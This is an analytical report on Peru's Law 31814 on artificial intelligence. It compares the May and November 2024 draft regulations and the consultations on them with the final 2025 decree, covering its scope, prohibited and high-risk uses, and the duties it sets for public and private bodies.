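# Peru's draft regulations for its artificial intelligence law (Law 31814) and the public consultations on them

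## The law, the two consultations and the path to the decree

Peru's Law 31814 of July 2023 promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for the country's economic and social development. The law is short and general, and Congress left the detailed rules to a regulation that the government would write. The government put a draft out for comment in May 2024 and a rewritten one in November 2024. On 9 September 2025 it published the final regulation, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), here called the decree. The free-expression research centre CELE, in *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), describes Peru as the first Latin American country with a legal framework specific to AI.

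The law is meant to promote AI as part of Peru's digital transformation while putting people and human rights first. It opens with six principles: security standards based on risk, a plurality of participants, internet governance, digital society, ethical development for responsible AI, and privacy. In the text put to the vote, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), Article 4 makes the Presidency of the Council of Ministers (PCM), the prime minister's office, the authority responsible for directing, evaluating and supervising the use of AI. The PCM acts through its digital government office, now the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (the Secretariat).

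The law has no express clause on whom it binds, and CELE points out that nearly all the detailed rules are in the decree. A company reading only the law could not have told which uses of AI were prohibited or what it had to do about the others. The law's single final provision therefore requires the executive to approve a regulation.

In Peru, laws passed by Congress rank above supreme decrees, which the president issues with the signatures of the ministers concerned. A regulation that fills in the details of a law is usually a supreme decree. Article 118 of the Constitution lets the president regulate laws without going against them or distorting them, which limits what a decree can add. A ministerial resolution is an order from a single minister and ranks below a supreme decree. Ministries use resolutions for tasks such as opening a consultation. Prepublication means publishing a draft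 rule for public comment before the government approves it.

Commenters compared the Peruvian texts with the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act bans a short list of practices as an unacceptable risk and allows high-risk uses, in listed areas such as education, employment and justice, only under strict requirements. Certain other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, and the rest are largely unregulated by the Act. The digital-rights groups Access Now and Hiperderecho called the Act the main reference for the May draft. León Pacheco (2025) wrote in *IA en el Perú* that the final text follows the European approach but classifies risks differently, and cited the government's explanatory memorandum for further comparisons with Korea, China and Canada.

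### The May 2024 consultation

The prime minister, Gustavo Adrianzén, opened the consultation with the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Resolución Ministerial N° 132-2024-PCM* (2024), signed on 30 April and published on 2 May. The PCM posted the draft regulation, the draft supreme decree that would approve it, and an explanatory memorandum on its website. Anyone could comment by email for thirty calendar days, from 3 May to 1 June.

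Two general rules governed this process. A 2009 decree required public bodies to publish draft rules at least thirty days before they were due to take effect, barring exceptional cases, and to let interested people comment. A 2022 decree required ministries to publish every draft regulation of this kind for public comment through a ministerial resolution.

There is no sign of an official draft from 2023. Anaís Zavala Huayzara, a regulation specialist at the Secretariat, called the May 2024 text the "first publication" when she described the process to Congress's science committee in April 2025. Her account, in Congreso de la República's *Comisión de Ciencia, Innovación y Tecnología, 16.ª Sesión Ordinaria* (2025), is the fullest official description of what happened between the drafts.

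Later sections refer often to two sets of comments from this round, both dated 31 May, the last working day before the deadline. One comes from Osiptel, the state telecommunications regulator. In *Comentarios al proyecto de reglamento de la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, its staff members Obregón and Espinoza Chavez (2024) reviewed the draft article by article and recommended that Osiptel send their review to the Secretariat as its institutional position. Their most far-reaching objection was to the draft's bans on certain uses of AI. They argued that restrictions on rights must already be in the law, and that a regulation may not go beyond it.

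The other is *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024), a joint submission by Access Now, which works on digital rights internationally, and Hiperderecho, a Peruvian association of lawyers and technology specialists. They wanted more regulation than the draft offered on several points, including human rights impact studies and a clearer division of duties between those who build AI systems and those who use them. They also asked for lighter treatment of small firms and time to adapt existing systems.

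Both submissions addressed the regulation's scope. In the May draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2024), the Secretariat applied the rules to public bodies and state-owned companies, and also to civil society, citizens, universities and the private sector "en lo que corresponda" (as far as applicable). Access Now and Hiperderecho read this as covering private companies but wanted the draft to say so explicitly, since a system can harm people's rights whoever runs it. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez wanted the draft to make clear that the rules covered telecoms companies' own uses of AI, such as chatbots and network monitoring. But they also warned that extending the regulation to private parties could hold the technology back, because private parties may do whatever the law does not forbid, while officials may do only what a rule permits.

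The decree drops the phrase "as far as applicable". Article 3 covers private-sector organisations that belong to the National Digital Transformation System, the state's umbrella for digital policy, alongside civil society, citizens and universities. This is firmer than the May wording, though a company could still ask what "belonging" to the system involves. Article 4 exempts personal use, as well as national defence and security, provided that such uses respect listed principles of the decree.

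The digital-rights groups had asked the Secretariat to limit the regulation to administrative bodies, arguing that judicial work raises separate risks and that the separation of powers is at stake. They did not get this limit. The decree's timetable includes the judiciary, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

### The impact analysis and the November 2024 consultation

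By September 2024 the Secretariat had used the comments to write a second version. It did not at first plan to do an ex ante regulatory impact analysis, which examines the problem a rule addresses, the alternatives to the rule and its likely costs and benefits before the rule is approved. It asked for an exemption from the Multisectoral Commission on Regulatory Quality, the government body that reviews these analyses. Such exemptions were not unusual, and the commission had granted one that August to the Ministry of Justice for new rules on publishing legislation (El Peruano, *Decreto Supremo Nº 009-2024-JUS*, 2024).

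In October the commission refused the exemption because, Zavala told Congress, the second version applied to private parties as well as public ones. This reason is a little odd, since the May draft had also listed the private sector. The Secretariat then published the new text and opened another consultation. By Zavala's account, the second consultation happened because of the commission's ruling, and with an exemption the September version might have gone forward for approval without it.

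The legal news service DataGuidance reported in *Peru* that the new draft opened for comment on 19 November 2024. According to the decree's recitals, the consultation on Facilita Perú, the state's platform for online forms, ran from 25 November to 6 December.

| | May draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period | 3 May to 1 June 2024 | 25 November to 6 December 2024 |
| Length | 30 calendar days | 12 calendar days, 10 of them working days |
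| Channel | Email | Online form, plus in-person sessions |
| Contributions received | About 1,000 | More than 2,300 |

Even counted from 19 November, people had 18 days to comment on the rewritten text, compared with 30 for the original. The online form and the meetings may have made it easier to take part, and the Secretariat collected more than twice as many contributions in less than half the time. But a short consultation favours organisations that already have lawyers following the regulations.

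The shorter, twelve-day comment period did not on its face breach the 2009 decree, because the thirty days in that decree ran from publication to entry into force. The government replaced the decree in August 2024 with *Decreto Supremo Nº 009-2024-JUS*, published in El Peruano, but drafts that already had a technical report stayed under the old rules. The May draft had such a report, though it is less clear that the same report could cover the text after the Secretariat rewrote it.

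### Who commented, and what became of the comments

The decree's recitals list the participants in each round as public bodies, the private sector, civil society and citizens for May, and the public sector, the private sector, universities and civil society for November. The figures in the table come from Zavala, who counted contributions ("aportes"), not submissions. Osiptel's report contains about two dozen separate remarks, so 2,300 contributions could have come from a few hundred participants or fewer.

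Zavala also told the committee that the Secretariat had accepted more than 60% of the November contributions in full or in part, which would be about 1,400. She did not say how many were accepted in full, and an agency can count a comment as partly accepted after changing one word. A table listing the Secretariat's reply to each comment would show how much of each was accepted, but neither the Congreso de la República transcript nor the decree mentions one. Without such a table, readers can see that a changed article matches a comment but cannot tell whether the comment caused the change.

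At least one public response to the draft came from universities. Specialists in AI for education from MetaRed, a network of Ibero-American universities, set out their observations in MetaRed's *Pronunciamiento de la Comunidad de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial para la Educación*.

The recitals record that the private sector took part in both rounds, but its contribution is harder to trace because the trade associations' best-documented letters concern other texts. ComexPerú (2024), which represents companies in foreign trade, wrote in April 2024 about a separate AI bill. It argued that any further rules should come through the regulation of Law 31814, because scattered legislation would cause confusion. *Comentarios al pre-dictamen* (2026), from the Latin American internet industry association ALAI, addresses a later proposal in Congress to amend Law 31814 itself on labelling, traceability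 and intellectual property.

### From revision to entry into force

A team that included lawyers and engineers worked through the November contributions until about March 2025. In February, during that work, the government approved the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 023-2025-PCM* (2025), which changed the rules for impact analysis and repealed the earlier regulation. The commission eventually cleared the file under the new rules.

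The Secretariat submitted its revised text to the commission about a week before Zavala appeared in Congress on 28 April. She expected an answer within roughly ten working days, then a joint review by the vice-ministers, who examine draft decrees together, and approval in June. President Dina Boluarte did not sign the decree until 8 September 2025, and the official gazette, *El Peruano*, published it the next day. The decree's recitals record the commission's favourable opinion on the impact-analysis file but do not include the analysis's findings.

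The decree is organized much like the May draft. The draft had 38 articles arranged in chapters, while the decree has 36 in six titles, with six final provisions. Both start with definitions and principles, then cover governance and, later, risk. Zavala said the revised version gave more room to promotion, innovation and funding.

The definitions changed more than the outline did. In the May draft, the Secretariat defined AI as a general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's well-being, which promotes AI more than it defines it. The decree calls AI a scientific discipline and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition of an AI system is almost identical to that of the OECD, the group of mostly rich democracies that Peru is applying to join. Zavala told the committee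 that the Secretariat was aligning the regulation's principles with those of the OECD and UNESCO, so there is an official explanation for this change that does not depend on the consultations.

The list of principles that the regulations add to the law's six went from eleven to ten. Respect for copyright is new, and a principle promoting shared access to public bodies' computing power is gone. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez had objected that sharing could disrupt projects already running on those machines and might force agencies to buy more capacity. The Secretariat did not add the principle of multi-stakeholder participation that Access Now and Hiperderecho had wanted, though the law already contains an equivalent.

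The decree took effect ninety working days after publication, on 22 January 2026 according to Osterling. Four of its final provisions had applied since 10 September 2025, and many of the duties phase in over the following years, on dates that depend on the sector and type of body.

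## Risk levels and prohibited uses

The May draft and the decree both sort uses of AI by how much harm they could do. A use may be banned, allowed under conditions, or left to the general rules.

In Article 14 of the May draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*, the Secretariat set four levels of risk to equal treatment, transparency and fundamental rights: unacceptable, high, medium and low. It listed uses for only the first two. Access Now and Hiperderecho objected that the draft gave no examples of medium or low risk and attached no duties to either. They also wanted criteria for classifying unlisted systems. The Secretariat was to write classification guidelines later, which might have filled the gap, but they were not available for comment in May.

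The decree defines two classes of use, prohibited and high-risk. Article 22 defines a prohibited use as one with an irreversible, significant and negative impact on people's fundamental rights or well-being. A high-risk use endangers life, dignity, freedom, physical safety or other fundamental rights, but is allowed under conditions. Any system outside the lists in Articles 23 and 24 counts as an "acceptable" risk, though it must still comply with the law and the regulation. The Secretariat removed the two empty levels.

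It may have done so before the second consultation. DataGuidance summarised the November draft as classifying risk as unacceptable and high, with no mention of medium or low. The policy database Digital Policy Alert recorded that the draft still prohibited systems in the unacceptable class. If DataGuidance's summary is complete on this point, only the May comments could have prompted the change. Neither summary lists the banned uses, so they do not show whether the new bans first appeared in the November draft or later.

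The label "uso indebido" (improper use) is a slightly unfortunate choice for the prohibited class. In the May draft, the term meant misuse, such as using a system for something other than its intended purpose. The decree uses it for the prohibited class but still uses it for ordinary misuse in its principle on safety.

### The bans one by one

The decree has six bans, up from three in the May draft. The table has seven rows because it lists scoring and the inference of sensitive traits separately, while the decree puts them in one lettered item.

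| Use | May draft | Decree |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Prohibited if likely to cause considerable harm | Prohibited, with no harm condition in the ban itself |
| Scoring people | Two forms of social scoring prohibited, both requiring a detrimental effect | Any evaluation or classification prohibited if discriminatory or disproportionate results violate rights |
| Inferring sensitive traits from biometrics | High risk | Prohibited |
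| Real-time biometric identification in public spaces | High risk | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Predicting crime by profiling | High risk | Prohibited |
| Autonomous lethal capacity | Not listed | Prohibited in the civil sphere |
| Mass surveillance | Not listed | Prohibited without a legal basis or if disproportionate |

**Manipulation.** The May draft prohibited changing a person's behaviour through subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of a particular group, when considerable harm was likely. Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted the harm condition removed. They argued that bypassing a person's consciousness already violates freedom of thought and dignity, and that the condition wrongly implied that someone's behaviour could be distorted for their benefit.

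The ban in the decree has no such condition. Article 23 prohibits influencing people's decisions in a deceptive or manipulative way, "especially" through subliminal techniques, exploiting cognitive, emotional or socioeconomic vulnerabilities, or misleading information. The word "especially" suggests that these are examples, so the ban may also cover other kinds of manipulation. The ban is narrower in one respect than the groups' proposal, which covered exploiting vulnerabilities "intentionally or not". Article 23 applies to systems intended for manipulation, so it might not cover a recommendation system that exploits vulnerable users as a side effect.

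But the harm condition also helped to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion. CELE criticises the final ban for not drawing that line. It suggests that a broad reading could cover news recommendations, targeted political advertising and conversational assistants that promote a position, and warns that this could discourage legitimate speech. The May wording would have allowed an anti-smoking campaign that plays on people's fears, because such a campaign is unlikely to cause considerable harm. Under the decree, its makers would have to argue that it is not manipulative. CELE finds the European definition unclear as well, although that definition at least requires the person to take a harmful decision they would not otherwise have taken.

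The May draft had two bans on rating how trustworthy a person or group is by quantifying their social conduct. One applied when the score harmed someone in a context unrelated to the data, such as when a city refuses someone housing because of their traffic fines. The other applied when the harm was unjustified or out of proportion to the conduct. Access Now and Hiperderecho again asked for a ban without conditions, arguing that even the intention to rate people's trustworthiness is contrary to their rights.

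The decree's wider ban covers any evaluation or classification of people or groups, whatever data is used, but still only if the practice causes or contributes to discriminatory or disproportionate results that violate fundamental rights. This condition makes the boundary with high-risk uses unclear. Credit scoring and hiring are listed as high-risk uses, which are allowed under conditions, yet a hiring system with discriminatory results seems to meet the terms of the ban. The employer could argue that Article 23 covers only systems "intended for" a prohibited purpose, and that nobody intended the discrimination.

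**Sensitive traits.** In the May draft, the Secretariat classed all biometric identification and categorisation of people as high-risk. Access Now and Hiperderecho replied that nobody can verify claims that some systems read political preference, sexual orientation or emotions from the body, and that these systems should be banned. The decree prohibits using biometric data to infer racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical convictions, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits emotions, but inferring them at work or in education is a high-risk use, except for medical and safety purposes.

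**Biometric identification.** The groups also proposed a ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voice and other human features in public spaces, whatever the purpose. The decree prohibits real-time biometric identification "for the categorisation" of people in public spaces. The phrase is awkward because identification means finding out who someone is by comparison with a database, while categorisation means assigning them to a group. Access Now and Hiperderecho had proposed a separate definition of each, but the decree defines neither. Read literally, the ban might not cover a camera that checks faces against a list of wanted people without categorising anyone. The exceptions count against that reading, because an exception for criminal investigations would hardly be needed if the ban did not cover ordinary identification.

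There are two exceptions. One is verification whose only purpose is to authenticate a digital identity. The other is the preliminary investigation of serious crimes, which include:

- crimes against life and health, such as aggravated homicide, contract killing, serious injury and femicide;
- crimes against liberty, including the search for missing persons to support investigations of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
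- crimes against property, such as aggravated robbery and extortion;
- crimes against the public administration, money laundering, drug trafficking and illegal mining;
- crimes against human dignity and sexual freedom, and those covered by the law against organised crime.

This list is long, and the words "such as" extend parts of it further. The entry for crimes against the public administration has no examples or limits. In Peru's Penal Code that category includes violence against officials and resistance to authority as well as corruption, so CELE's worry that police could use the exception to identify people at protests has some basis. CELE notes that the exception requires neither a judge's prior authorisation nor independent oversight, and the Peruvian rules do not recognise a right to anonymity in public. The exception for missing persons, by contrast, is oddly narrow. It is tied to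 investigating serious crimes, so it might not cover a search for a person with dementia who has wandered off.

The ban also covers only real-time identification, so it does not apply to police who run recorded footage through a face-matching system the next day. In May such a system would have been high risk, but the high-risk list in the decree, as printed, does not include biometric identification. This use has therefore dropped from high risk to acceptable, unless the list's general clause on threats to rights covers it. The groups had asked for stricter treatment of biometrics, but the decree may treat this use more leniently.

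The May draft treated a broad set of law-enforcement tools as high risk, including systems that assess how likely a person is to offend or reoffend, build criminal profiles, detect forgeries, check the reliability of evidence or help run prisons. Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted all of them prohibited. They argued that profiling people from large datasets amounts to sentencing them before a trial, and that continuing to monitor people who have served their sentences undermines the constitutional aim of rehabilitation. They added that the authorities need a court order to intercept private communications and should not get around such guarantees by feeding personal data into an AI system.

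The decree prohibits using profiling or a personality assessment to predict that an individual will commit a crime, which meets the central demand. Because the ban concerns predictions about a person, it does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur. It also does not cover forgery detection or the evaluation of evidence, where the presumption-of-innocence argument is weaker.

Article 23.4 allows systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime. The assessment must rest on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to existing criminal activity, and the system must have human oversight, transparency and auditability. This allowance sensibly complements the ban on crime prediction, and the European AI Act attaches a similar one to its own ban. But Article 23.4 refers to letter e, on biometric identification, although its subject matter belongs with letter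 f, on crime prediction.

The allowance applies "without prejudice to" letter e, which most naturally means that the limits on biometric identification stay as they are. The slip, if it is one, could matter because police might instead read the allowance as another exception to those limits, covering any crime and not only those listed. The government could remove the doubt by correcting a single letter.

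The ban on autonomous lethal capacity covers systems that decide without human supervision and can injure or kill people "in the civil sphere". The decree does not define the civil sphere, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover an armed police drone. Access Now and Hiperderecho included no similar ban in the list they proposed.

**Mass surveillance.** The ban on mass surveillance is also missing from the groups' proposed list, although it fits their general concerns. It applies when surveillance has no legal basis, or when it has or could have a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights. CELE reads the reference to a legal basis as a significant exception, and notes that Peru's Congress has repeatedly passed surveillance laws of doubtful compatibility with human rights standards. But the two conditions are alternatives, so the wording bans disproportionate surveillance even if a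 law authorises it. Enforcement is the bigger weakness. CELE wants a judge to approve such systems beforehand and regular reviews of whether they are still needed, and Article 23 provides for neither.

Several of these changes match what Access Now and Hiperderecho requested, but that is weak evidence that the groups influenced the text. The Secretariat could have gone back to the European AI Act, which has the same bans on inferring sensitive traits, real-time identification and crime prediction by profiling. CELE calls the Peruvian ban on real-time identification practically identical to the European one apart from its exceptions. The Peruvian list of sensitive traits also closely follows the European list, whereas the groups' proposed article had no such list.

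### Whether the harm condition comes back

The manipulation ban no longer includes a harm condition, but Article 22 defines prohibited uses in general by their harm. If a use had to meet that definition as well as appear in Article 23, the threshold would be higher than in May, because harm can be considerable and still reversible. For example, a company with a manipulative sales chatbot could argue that the harm is reversible because customers can return the goods.

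The rest of the text mostly counts against this reading. Article 23 prohibits the listed uses without referring back to the definition, and Article 22 classifies systems as acceptable by checking them against the lists in Articles 23 and 24. The definition seems more likely to explain why the listed uses are banned than to add a further test. If so, Access Now and Hiperderecho got what they wanted on manipulation.

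The definition could also be read the opposite way, as a seventh ban covering any use that irreversibly damages rights. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the rule that unlisted uses are acceptable. The Secretariat could settle both points without an amendment, because the decree lets it issue binding opinions on how to interpret AI rules.

### Defence and national security

The article on scope in the May draft did not exempt the armed forces or intelligence services. Article 4 of the decree exempts defence and security uses, even from the six bans. These uses must still respect the principles of protection of fundamental rights, non-discrimination, safety and proportionality, oversight, and accountability, but these do not include transparency or the privacy of personal data.

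An intelligence agency could therefore use real-time face recognition in a public square without relying on the list of serious crimes. If it acted disproportionately, the exemption would lapse and the bans would apply again. However, Article 4 does not name anyone to check proportionality, and the decree does not define national security. The decree also promotes military AI by making defence and national security solutions eligible for its sandbox, a controlled environment for testing systems under relaxed rules.

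Access Now and Hiperderecho had warned about such exemptions in May, as part of a broader objection to sorting AI by risk. They argued that a risk-based design balances human rights guarantees against innovation, then adds exceptions for national security or migration control and bans that apply only if harm follows. In their view, these exceptions and conditions show how to avoid the rules. They asked the Secretariat to abandon the design and start from human rights.

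The Secretariat kept the risk classes. This was to be expected, partly because risk-based security standards are among the principles of Law 31814. Classes also let the state put the heaviest duties on the systems most likely to do damage. The groups did not propose an alternative structure, and most of their submission suggests improvements to the risk-based one. Still, the defence exemption and the long list of crimes are fair examples of what they predicted.

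### Whether a regulation can ban these uses

The most basic objection to the bans came from within the state. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez, Osiptel's reviewers, warned that a regulation cannot restrict rights unless the law already does. Law 31814 itself bans no uses of AI. Their warning concerned Article 15 of the May draft, which they saw as in effect a series of prohibitions, but they did not develop it further.

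The decree's recitals cite the president's constitutional power to regulate laws, the Secretariat's authority to direct and supervise the use of AI, and the provision of Law 31814 that calls for a regulation. These support having a regulation, but they do not show that it may create new prohibitions. The government later doubled the number of prohibitions.

Several of the bans can be defended as applications of the law's requirement that AI respect human rights. Discrimination and surveillance without a legal basis were already largely prohibited. The objection is also weaker for government ministries and agencies, because the executive can restrict what its own bodies do, and the decree has no fines of its own. It is strongest for private companies and for bans on conduct that no other law clearly prohibits, such as some forms of manipulation. CELE also invokes the principle of legality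 against the manipulation ban, but its complaint is that the ban is vague, which Congress could not fix by copying the same words into a law. Peru's Constitution allows a claim called *acción popular* against regulations that infringe the Constitution or a law, so a court could decide whether the bans are valid.

Osiptel's other request is in tension with this one. Because the technology changes quickly, Obregón and Espinoza Chavez suggested that the Secretariat avoid closed lists, or state that further uses could be added as AI develops. But if a ban requires a law, a list that officials can extend is harder to defend than a fixed one.

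The May draft already allowed the Secretariat, after assessing the risk, to update the lists of unacceptable and high-risk uses by its own resolution. It had to coordinate with the data protection authority on bans that involved personal data. It could also revise the risk categories. The Secretariat could therefore have banned a previously lawful product without a new decision by the president or the ministers.

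The decree's articles on classification no longer give the Secretariat this power, so adding a seventh ban would presumably take another supreme decree. A developer or implementer may instead ask the Secretariat whether a system falls under the prohibited or high-risk uses. The query is voluntary. Articles 23 and 24 do not set a deadline for the answer, state its legal effect, or allow the people on whom a system is used to submit a query.

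The lists remain fairly open because much of their wording is open-ended. The manipulation ban is defined through examples, and the high-risk list includes a general clause on threats to rights. The Secretariat can no longer add entries, but it still has considerable influence over how far the existing ones reach because it can issue guidelines and binding interpretations.

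## High-risk uses and the duties attached to them

Both the May draft and the decree allow high-risk uses under conditions. An organisation therefore has to work out whether its system is on the high-risk list and, if so, which duties apply.

### The two lists

The Secretariat listed nine groups of activities as high risk in Article 14.2 of the May draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*. Article 24 of the decree keeps most of these groups but changes the details of nearly all of them.

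| Area | May draft | Decree |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Selecting, evaluating, hiring and dismissing people | The same, plus setting working conditions |
| Credit | Evaluating people's credit | The same, except for detecting financial fraud |
| Education | Admission and assessment in education and vocational training | Admission, assessment and exam monitoring of children and adolescents, unless the system only supplements a teacher's assessment |
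| Health | Access to care, diagnosis, prognosis, emergency priority and evaluation of sensitive data | Much the same, plus screening |
| Social programmes | Access, priority and termination, including for emergency services | Access, priority and termination, plus the targeting of households |
| Critical infrastructure | Security support for critical national assets | Managing critical national assets |
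| Courts | Helping judges decide cases or interpret law and facts | Not listed |
| Emotions | Assessment by law-enforcement authorities | Inference at work and in education, except for medical or safety purposes |
| Opaque systems | Any system without a way to interpret its results | Not listed |
| Other uses | None | General clause on threats to life and rights |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued new draft of Regulation of Law no. 31814* summarizes the November draft without naming any of the high-risk uses, so the changes in the table could have been made before or after the second consultation.

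The rule on opaque systems, which the decree drops, could have had the widest reach of any on the May list. Developers of large language models cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, so an accountant who drafted letters with a chatbot might have been running a high-risk system. The rule's reach would have depended largely on what counted as a mechanism for interpreting results, which the draft did not define.

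Opacity can still matter under the general clause. This covers any use that endangers life, physical safety, freedom, dignity or fundamental rights, if it is also very likely to stigmatise, discriminate or produce cultural bias, or is very complex for humans to supervise. The accountant's letters would be very unlikely to qualify. The clause gives Osiptel's reviewers, Obregón and Espinoza Chavez, roughly the open-ended list they had asked for, but it leaves organisations to judge what counts as "very likely". CELE makes a similar complaint about the whole list. The European AI Act specifies types of automated decision within each sector, whereas Peru's broader categories leave it unclear which systems must meet the stricter requirements.

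The Secretariat also removed AI that supports judges from the high-risk list. Access Now and Hiperderecho had wanted the courts left outside the regulation and specific safeguards for any AI that assists judges. They pointed out that the May draft mentioned the courts in its high-risk list but not in its article on scope, and they cited pilots such as Justo, which drafts court orders in limited situations without ruling on the merits. The Secretariat kept the courts within the regulation. A tool that suggests to a judge how to read a statute is now classed as an acceptable risk unless the general clause covers it.

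This may not have been entirely deliberate. The decree's articles on human oversight still name justice as a sector, although no entry on the high-risk list concerns it. The list in the official gazette also jumps from letter b to letter e. Two entries may have been removed at a late stage, but a numbering mistake would leave the same gap.

Most of the May draft's law-enforcement entry is also gone. Crime prediction is now banned, but the entry's other tools, including software that helps run prisons or assesses a suspect's emotional state, are on neither the high-risk list nor the banned list.

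Emotion inference at work and in education is new to the list, added in a sentence without its own letter at the end of the health entry. The European Act prohibits this use, as CELE notes, with the same medical and safety exception. Under the Peruvian text, a call centre that meets the conditions may monitor whether its staff sound cheerful.

Other changes narrow the list. The education entry now covers only children and adolescents, which excludes software that ranks adult applicants to a university. Its exception for supplementary tools could also cover a program that marks essays for a teacher to approve, and the decree does not specify how closely the teacher must check the marks. The exception for fraud detection in credit matches one in the European Act. This exception is sensible for a bank that monitors card payments, but a fraud alert can also stop someone from getting a loan.

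### Who counts as an implementer

The May draft placed nearly all the duties on the "implementer", which it defined as any person or organisation that uses an AI system for more than personal activities. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez suggested another name. They argued that the definition described a user of AI services, and that readers could confuse the term "implementer" with the firms that assemble AI technologies into a product.

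Access Now and Hiperderecho objected that the draft did not define a personal activity, which left the line between implementers and ordinary users unclear. They also said that it gave implementers tasks that belong to design and development, and that it mentioned providers, distributors and importers without defining them. The groups noted that the draft defined implementers as the EU's AI Act defines "deployers", the organisations that use a system, and asked why the Secretariat had defined only this role.

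Much of the trouble comes from what the May draft borrowed from the European Act. The Act places most of the technical requirements for high-risk systems, such as checking the training data, on the provider that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The draft applied the European definition of a deployer to its "implementer" but gave the implementer duties much like those of a European provider. Article 21 even made the implementer liable for violations of fundamental rights that arose during a system's development.

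The decree defines three roles:

- A developer designs, programs or trains an AI system.
- An implementer integrates or deploys one in a production or operating process.
- A user is an individual, distinct from both, who interacts with the system actively or passively to get a result, benefit from its functions or solve a problem.

These definitions address the complaint about names, but not the request to divide the duties. Article 31 gives a single list of obligations to "the developer or implementer". If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the article does not specify whether the bank, the vendor or both must document the algorithm's logic. The bank may not know that logic, while the vendor may not know how the bank uses the scores. The decree has no equivalent of the May draft's liability article, so injured people would have to rely on the general law.

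### Whether private companies were bound

The dispute over the regulation's scope also affected these duties. Article 16 of the May draft set the duties for high-risk systems without distinguishing between public and private implementers. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez asked the Secretariat to consider whether all of these duties could apply to private firms, such as telecoms companies, and whether it could monitor those firms. Access Now and Hiperderecho considered any exemption for companies to be unjustified unequal treatment.

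The decree has separate chapters for the public and private sectors. Articles 28 to 30 set obligations for public bodies, and Articles 31 to 33 set obligations and good practices for private organisations. A company would now struggle to argue that the regulation does not bind it at all. The groups got clear coverage of companies, but not the equal treatment they had argued for, because public bodies have heavier duties.

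Some private companies may have to follow the public-sector chapter. The decree takes its definition of public administration from the general law on administrative procedure, which includes private companies that provide public services under a state concession. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez thought the May draft's reference to the same law covered telecoms concession holders. The decree also sets a deadline for these companies to meet the public-sector duties. A telephone company might therefore have to carry out an impact assessment where a supermarket would not, although the decree leaves unclear whether this applies to everything the company does or only to the public service.

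### The ten duties in the May draft

Under Article 16, the implementer of a high-risk system had to:

1. identify and assess the risks of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse;
2. adopt risk-management measures that an independent third party had evaluated, and report the remaining risks;
3. make the training, validation and test data more relevant, representative and complete, and check their sources for bias;
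4. set up a programme for tracing the data and procedures involved;
5. automatically log when each use began and ended, the reference databases, the input data and the operator, and keep the log for at least six months;
6. write detailed reports on how the system was validated in real settings;
7. instruct the people using it on its purpose, accuracy, security and maintenance;
8. provide for a human who could interrupt, review and correct its results, with training on the tendency to trust automated results too much;
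9. build in security against errors and unauthorised use;
10. suspend the system if a significant risk appeared and no other measure could control it.

An organisation that bought its system could show compliance more easily if the product had widely recognised certificates covering all ten duties. These had to be based on international standards and issued by independent auditors. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez replied that many AI applications had no such certificates. Without one, a small clinic would have had to answer for data and validation methods that only its supplier knew.

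### What replaced them

| Subject | May draft, all implementers | Decree, private organisations | Decree, public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Compulsory, with independent evaluation of the measures | Voluntary impact assessment | Compulsory impact assessment |
| Records | Automatic log of each use, kept for six months | Up-to-date register describing the system | Documented measures against risks found in the assessment |
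| Human control | All high-risk systems | High-risk systems, for decisions affecting named sectors | The same as for private organisations |
| Security | Security by design | Internal policies and procedures | Audits before launch and throughout operation |
| Suspension | Compulsory if nothing else controls a significant risk | No express duty | No express duty |

Article 31 sets four duties for private developers and implementers. They must keep a register of each high-risk system's operating principles, data sources, algorithmic logic and expected social and ethical impacts. They must also have policies on security, privacy, transparency and accountability, teach their staff about the risks of AI, and provide human oversight of certain high-risk decisions. The duties on policies and staff training apply whatever the level of risk, so a bakery that runs a customer chatbot has them too. Access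 Now and Hiperderecho had asked for lighter rules for small firms, but the decree gives these firms the same duties and more time to comply.

The register describes how a system works in general, so it can't replace the May draft's log, which would have recorded what information went into the system on a given day and who ran it. Someone who suspected that a lender had rejected them because of their address could have used the log to help prove it. The register might show that the system considers addresses, but not what happened in that person's case.

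Public bodies have more duties than private companies. Whenever they develop an AI system, they must use the Peruvian version of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including their policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. For private companies, the Secretariat only promotes the standard. Article 29 also requires public bodies to manage risks and incidents, build in privacy, and audit their systems for security weaknesses and bias. These measures are not limited to high-risk systems. The article does not require an outside auditor, so neither sector has an equivalent to the independent evaluation in the May draft.

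Some public bodies probably cannot afford this. The decree makes them pay from their existing budgets, with no extra money from the Treasury. Obregón and Espinoza Chavez had raised concerns about the cost of training staff and suggested giving ministries' unspent funds to lower levels of government. A ministry with its own technology office may manage, but a poor regional government could find the audits hard to fund.

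### Impact assessments

The May draft did not require an impact assessment, although its duties to assess risks and have the measures evaluated partly overlapped with one. It only provided for guidelines that would include an "ethical impact" assessment, a term Access Now and Hiperderecho distrusted because the draft did not explain it. They asked for compulsory human rights impact studies before deployment, to identify a system's risks and provide evidence for classifying it, and cited Article 27 of the European Act.

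Article 30 of the decree, issued by the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, requires public bodies to analyse the impact of a high-risk system before developing or deploying it. If the analysis finds a threat to fundamental rights or a risk of wrong automated decisions, the developer or implementer must make and document adjustments before the final launch. Article 32 describes almost the same analysis for private organisations but makes it voluntary.

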